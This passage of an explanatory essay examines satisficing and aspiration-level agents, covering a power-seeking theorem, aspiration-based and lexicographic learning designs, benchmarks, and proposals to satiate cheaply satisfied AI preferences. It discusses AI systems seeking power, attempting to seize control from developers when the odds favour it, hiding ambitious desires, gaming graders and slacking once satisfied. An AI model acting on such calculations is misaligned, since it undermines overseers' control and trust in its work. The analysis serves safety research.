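If each agent would still be better off with more, only the last outcome is efficient. If both agents' utility is capped at their aspiration levels, the first three outcomes are efficient too, because neither agent can gain more. So Armstrong's remark is true of satisficers like Simon's house seller but false of satiated agents.

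Concern for others can also restore efficiency. If A has an aspiration level of 5 and follows the benevolent rule, it offers all six loaves for two and a half bundles. A then has exactly 5 and B has 15.5, which is efficient but far from equal.

### Do satisficers seek power?

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, give a reason to doubt that a satisficer will usually choose a harmless plan when its target permits both harmless and harmful ones. An agent seeks power, in their sense, when it moves to a position from which it could achieve a wide range of goals. Their satisficer chooses with equal probability among all options whose expected utility is at least some threshold.

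Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the result with the video game Pac-Man. The player can go left and be killed by a ghost, or go right and get either a cherry or an apple. Staying alive keeps two outcomes open instead of one. They don't assume which outcome the player prefers, so they check what the player does under all six ways of assigning utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes. With a threshold of 3, the outcomes worth 10 and 5 are acceptable.

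| Utility of dying | Number of assignments | Satisficer's chance of staying alive | Maximiser's chance of staying alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Averaged over the six assignments, both agents stay alive two thirds of the time. An agent that ignored its utilities and picked one of the three outcomes at random would do the same. Both agents tend to survive because survival allows more outcomes than death does, and satisficing does not reduce this tendency.

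The general theorem compares a small set of options A with a larger set B that contains n copies of A. This means that relabelling the outcomes can turn A into n different parts of B while leaving the agent's full list of options unchanged. In the game, swapping death with the cherry or with the apple gives two copies. Under the theorem, for every assignment of utility that makes a satisficer more likely to choose from A, there are at least n that make it more likely to choose from B.

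Ties count for neither side, which makes the result weaker for satisficers than it sounds. In the example, survival is the likelier choice in two of the six assignments, death is likelier in none, and the other four are ties. The theorem still holds, because it requires only that at least twice as many assignments favour survival as favour death. But Turner and Tadepalli write in their caption that two thirds of the assignments strictly favour survival under every decision rule they tabulate, while their figures for the satisficer give only one third.

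It also depends on how the satisficer chooses among acceptable options. Turner and Tadepalli prove similar results for a broad class of rules based only on expected utility, including a form of quantilizing in which the agent picks at random from the top few per cent of its options. A rule with a second criterion may fall outside that class. For example, if dying takes the fewest moves and the player follows the minimalistic rule with n as the number of moves, the player dies whenever dying is good enough, which happens in four assignments out of six. If staying alive took fewer moves, a player following the same rule would survive even more often than one choosing at random.

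Finally, the theorem counts every reassignment of utilities equally, whereas designers choose goals for a purpose. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad argues that such theorems fail to establish the kind of power-seeking needed to support the claim that AI may soon threaten humanity's existence. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that they haven't proved that anyone will build such agents. Their result is a good reason not to rely on a low target alone, though it doesn't give us much basis for predicting what a particular satisficer will do.

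### Targets with a ceiling

Dima, Heitzig and colleagues designed an algorithm that uses the freedom an agent has when several policies would meet its target. The agent receives a set of acceptable expected totals. This set can have an upper limit as well as a lower one, so the agent can fail by getting too much. It can also cover several quantities at once, such as the number of oranges bought and the money spent.

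An agent told to get 4 units on average could take 10 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise. The algorithm is meant to avoid such swings between extremes. As an example with a single quantity, suppose a robot has to bring home four baskets of firewood on average. At each step, it first works out the lowest and highest expected totals it could still achieve after each possible action. These are 1 and 3 baskets if it gathers wood by hand, and 6 and 10 if it takes a lorry.

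1. The robot picks a first action by any criterion its designers like. Suppose it picks gathering by hand.
2. It can't expect four baskets that way, so it sets its target for that action to the nearest possible value, 3.
3. It picks a second action that errs in the other direction. The lorry's nearest possible value is 6.
4. It chooses between the two at random, with a probability p of gathering by hand that makes the average right: 3p + 6(1 − p) = 4, so p = 2/3.
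5. It carries out the chosen action and remembers the target that goes with it.

A second case shows how the target changes with luck. Suppose the robot can instead take a handcart, which allows any expected total from 2 to 10 baskets. Its target of 4 is within that range, so it needs no second action. The road is equally likely to be open or blocked. If it is open, the robot can expect between 3 and 15 baskets, and if it is blocked, between 1 and 5. The target of 4 was a quarter of the way up the original range, so the robot now aims a quarter of the way up the new one, at 6 or at 2, which average 4 as required. When the road is blocked, the robot settles for two baskets, whereas Armstrong's ordinary satisficer would do everything it could to get back to its target.

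An agent told to get at least 4 starts as a satisficer. But Dima and colleagues point out that the algorithm tends to shrink the acceptable range as it runs. The agent may later rule out the highest totals, which a satisficer would still accept.

Many actions can serve in the first step. Dima and colleagues suggest several ways to choose among them. The agent can prefer actions that make the total less variable, or that resemble what people or other agents usually do in similar tasks. It can also avoid positions with high "disordering potential", which is the entropy, or unpredictability, of the most unpredictable future the agent could cause from there, whether through malfunction or on purpose. If a robot can move directly to either of two final states from one room and to any of eight from another, the rooms' disordering potentials are log₂ 2 = 1 bit and log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so the robot should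 prefer the first room.

Dima and colleagues advise against simply minimising any of these measures, because that would bring back the dangers of optimisation. They suggest combining the measures into a penalty g and choosing each action with probability proportional to exp(−βg), where a larger β makes the agent favour low penalties more strongly. If β is 1, an agent choosing between two actions with penalties of 1 and 3 takes the first about 88 per cent of the time. They regard the randomness as a safeguard, since a randomly chosen action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way.

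None of the suggested measures counts what other agents get, but designers could also set a target for the other agent's payoff. If they require an expected payoff of 4 to 6 for the agent and at least 6 for the other, then of the six options, (6,8) and (4,6) qualify. A lottery that gives (10,0) with probability 0.2 and (3,9) with probability 0.8 also qualifies, since its averages are 4.4 and 7.2, even though the first outcome leaves the other agent with nothing and the second leaves the agent below its own level. The algorithm also allows targets for the probability of an event, so designers could require, for instance, that the other agent have no more than a five per cent chance of getting nothing.

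The guarantee covers only expected totals and assumes that the agent has an accurate model of a finite world in which no situation recurs. One part of the preparation has no proven time limit, although experiments suggest that the time it takes grows only in proportion to the number of quantities. Dima and colleagues report only preliminary results, with a single quantity, for agents that learn about their world by trial and error.

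### Meeting one objective, then the next

Another design for learning agents gives the surplus a purpose more directly. In thresholded lexicographic learning, designers rank the objectives and set a threshold for each one except the last. The agent learns to estimate how much of each objective an action will bring. It compares actions on the first objective, counting nothing above the threshold, and uses the second objective only to break ties. If Q₁ and Q₂ are the two estimates and t is the threshold, it ranks actions by

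min(Q₁, t), and then by Q₂.

This is the benevolent rule if the first objective is the agent's own payoff, with a threshold of 4, and the second is the other agent's payoff. The agent then chooses (6,8) from the six options.

The design can fail when the threshold is out of reach, because the second objective then hardly matters. With a threshold of 11, every option falls short and the agent takes (10,0). It would give up any amount of the other's payoff for the smallest gain in its own.

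Small errors in learning can have the same effect. Suppose the only options are (10,0) and (4,6), and the agent estimates its own payoff from the second at 3.9 instead of 4. It then takes (10,0), and the other agent gets 0 instead of 6.

A third failure arises when payoffs come in stages. Suppose an agent with a threshold of 4 units already has 3. It can take 1 more, which leaves 6 for the other agent, or 4 more, which leaves nothing. Taking 1 would be enough, but learning methods usually estimate only future rewards, so the agent compares 1 and 4 with its threshold and takes 4. Its designers can prevent this by making it keep track of what it already has, though it then has many more situations to learn about. Dima and colleagues' algorithm avoids the mistake by subtracting what the agent has received before setting the next target.

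### Do learning systems stop at a target?

For many biological needs, too much is as harmful as too little. The body, for example, keeps its temperature within a narrow range, which is a form of homeostasis. A designer can imitate this by giving the agent a penalty of (x − 4)², where x is the amount it has. At 10 units the penalty is 36, so the agent gains by getting rid of six. The penalty falls to zero whether it gives them to somebody else or throws them away, so the agent is indifferent between the two.

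Roland Pihlakas and colleagues have built benchmarks that test how well agents keep quantities near their targets, balance several objectives and share resources. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms, which learn from rewards by trial and error, did not handle these tasks well, and early attempts to improve them by having them imitate good behaviour did not fully solve the problem. In tests published in 2025, language models sometimes went on maximising a quantity after it had reached its target.

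A system may interpret a stated aspiration level correctly and still not stop once it reaches that level, which matters for every design that relies on one. The language models tested worked in simplified text-only worlds, and developers have since replaced them with much more capable ones. The results show that the failure is possible, but not how common it is in current systems.

### Giving AI systems what they cheaply want

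Developers don't fully control what their systems come to want. Training might leave a system wanting high scores from whoever grades its work, for example. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, published in 2026 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes that developers satisfy such wants when doing so takes few resources, as long as they don't catch the system undermining their control. Here the developers bring the agent up to its aspiration level in the hope of changing what it does next, and the agent has no surplus to share.

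The post compares such wants to hunger. Most people would steal if they had no other way to eat, but a hungry person can still be good when food is easy to get. A hungry dog works hard for a trainer who controls the food, but it is less reliable than a fed dog when the trainer is out of sight and a bag of food has spilled nearby. Redwood Research has in mind AI systems doing safety research that people can't easily check, where the system may find a way to score highly without doing the work well.

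The proposed method measures how much is enough for a system. Developers look for a guaranteed payment that the system values as much as a gamble with a 99 per cent chance of the cheap thing it wants most and a 1 per cent chance of a neutral outcome. If the neutral outcome is worth 0 to the system and the thing it wants most is worth 1, the payment is worth 0.99.

Suppose the system believes with probability c that the developers will pay, and that an attempt to seize control would succeed with probability p. If success brings only the same cheap thing, and failure brings the neutral outcome, the system cooperates as long as

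p < 0.99c.

When the payment is worth 0.8 (c = 0.8), the agent cooperates unless its chance of success is above about 79 per cent. If the payment were worth only 0.3, a 24 per cent chance would be enough for the agent not to cooperate.

The developers pay for each task separately, so the system, unlike the satiated owner in the bread market, always has something to lose. A system whose wants were all permanently met would be content, but its developers could no longer influence it by withholding payment.

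### Plenty and the incentive to fight

Eric Drexler, in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, makes a related argument about people, companies and states. He suggests that AI could enormously increase available resources, and that rivals who expect this have less reason to fight over shares. His model uses logarithmic utility, so each doubling of an agent's resources is worth the same amount.

Suppose two rivals each hold half of the present total. They can share the future total equally, or one can try to seize 90 per cent of it. If the attempt fails, both keep only what they have now. The table uses Drexler's three levels of expansion and natural logarithms, and adds the chance of success needed to make the attempt worthwhile.

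| Future total | Gain from half | Gain from 90% | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged | 0 | 0.59 | any |
| 1.5 times | 0.41 | 0.99 | above 41% |
| 1,000 times | 6.91 | 7.50 | above 92% |

The extra gain from 90 per cent is 0.59 in every row, so logarithmic utility by itself doesn't make greed less rewarding. Drexler concedes in a note that the formula gives every doubling the same value, and argues that people care less about doubling a huge windfall than about doubling what they have now. Even without that assumption, expansion discourages conflict because each side has more to lose. If half of the larger total fully meets one side's wants, that side gains nothing by seizing more and should take no risk to get it.

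### What satiation leaves behind

Both arguments weaken if some wants have no upper limit. Drexler mentions the desire for status and power over others. If two rivals each want to have more than the other, no increase in the total can satisfy both. Redwood Research adds wants that developers can't easily satisfy, such as influence over the model that a company deploys, or over events far away or in the distant future. If seizing control would bring the system something worth 10 on the scale used above, instead of 1, and c is 0.8, it would be worth trying with a success chance of only 8 per cent, even though the developers meet all its easily satisfied wants.

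Meeting a system's easily satisfied wants may also give its other wants more influence. Redwood Research describes a system whose motives are 90 per cent easy to satisfy and 10 per cent ambitious and hostile. Once the developers satisfy the 90 per cent, the hostile motives largely determine what the system does, although it would still have a strong reason to avoid getting caught. Redwood's post compares this to a government keeping its citizens well fed, which may make them less desperate but gives those who oppose the regime more time to organise.

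Satiation therefore works like the first stage of thresholded lexicographic learning, and the outcome depends on the system's next strongest motivation. If that is to help, the system can concentrate on doing the work well. If it is to save effort, the system may give up after its code fails a test for the tenth time, when an unsatisfied system would have kept trying. Redwood Research suggests a small bonus for good work, or some further training, to prevent this.

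Further training could raise the aspiration level. A system that learns to work hard for the bonus may come to treat the guaranteed payment as normal and stop valuing it, much like Simon's agents, whose aspiration levels also shift. The developers would then have to pay more for the same cooperation, and cheap payments might eventually stop being enough.

The developers also have to find out what the system wants, but the system may not believe their promises or may expect them to disapprove of its answer. When the post's author tried a version of the method on the language model Claude Opus 4.6, offering a $50 donation to charity as the certain payment, the model generally denied having preferences of its own. In one of two conversations it reluctantly chose the donation, and in the other it refused to choose. The offer in the first conversation was faulty because the gamble could never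 be better than the certain payment. Two conversations are very little evidence of whether the method would work.

Before deploying a system widely, developers can measure whether it puts in less effort once its aspiration level is met. It will be harder to establish that the system has no ambitious desires left, because a system with such desires has a reason to hide them.
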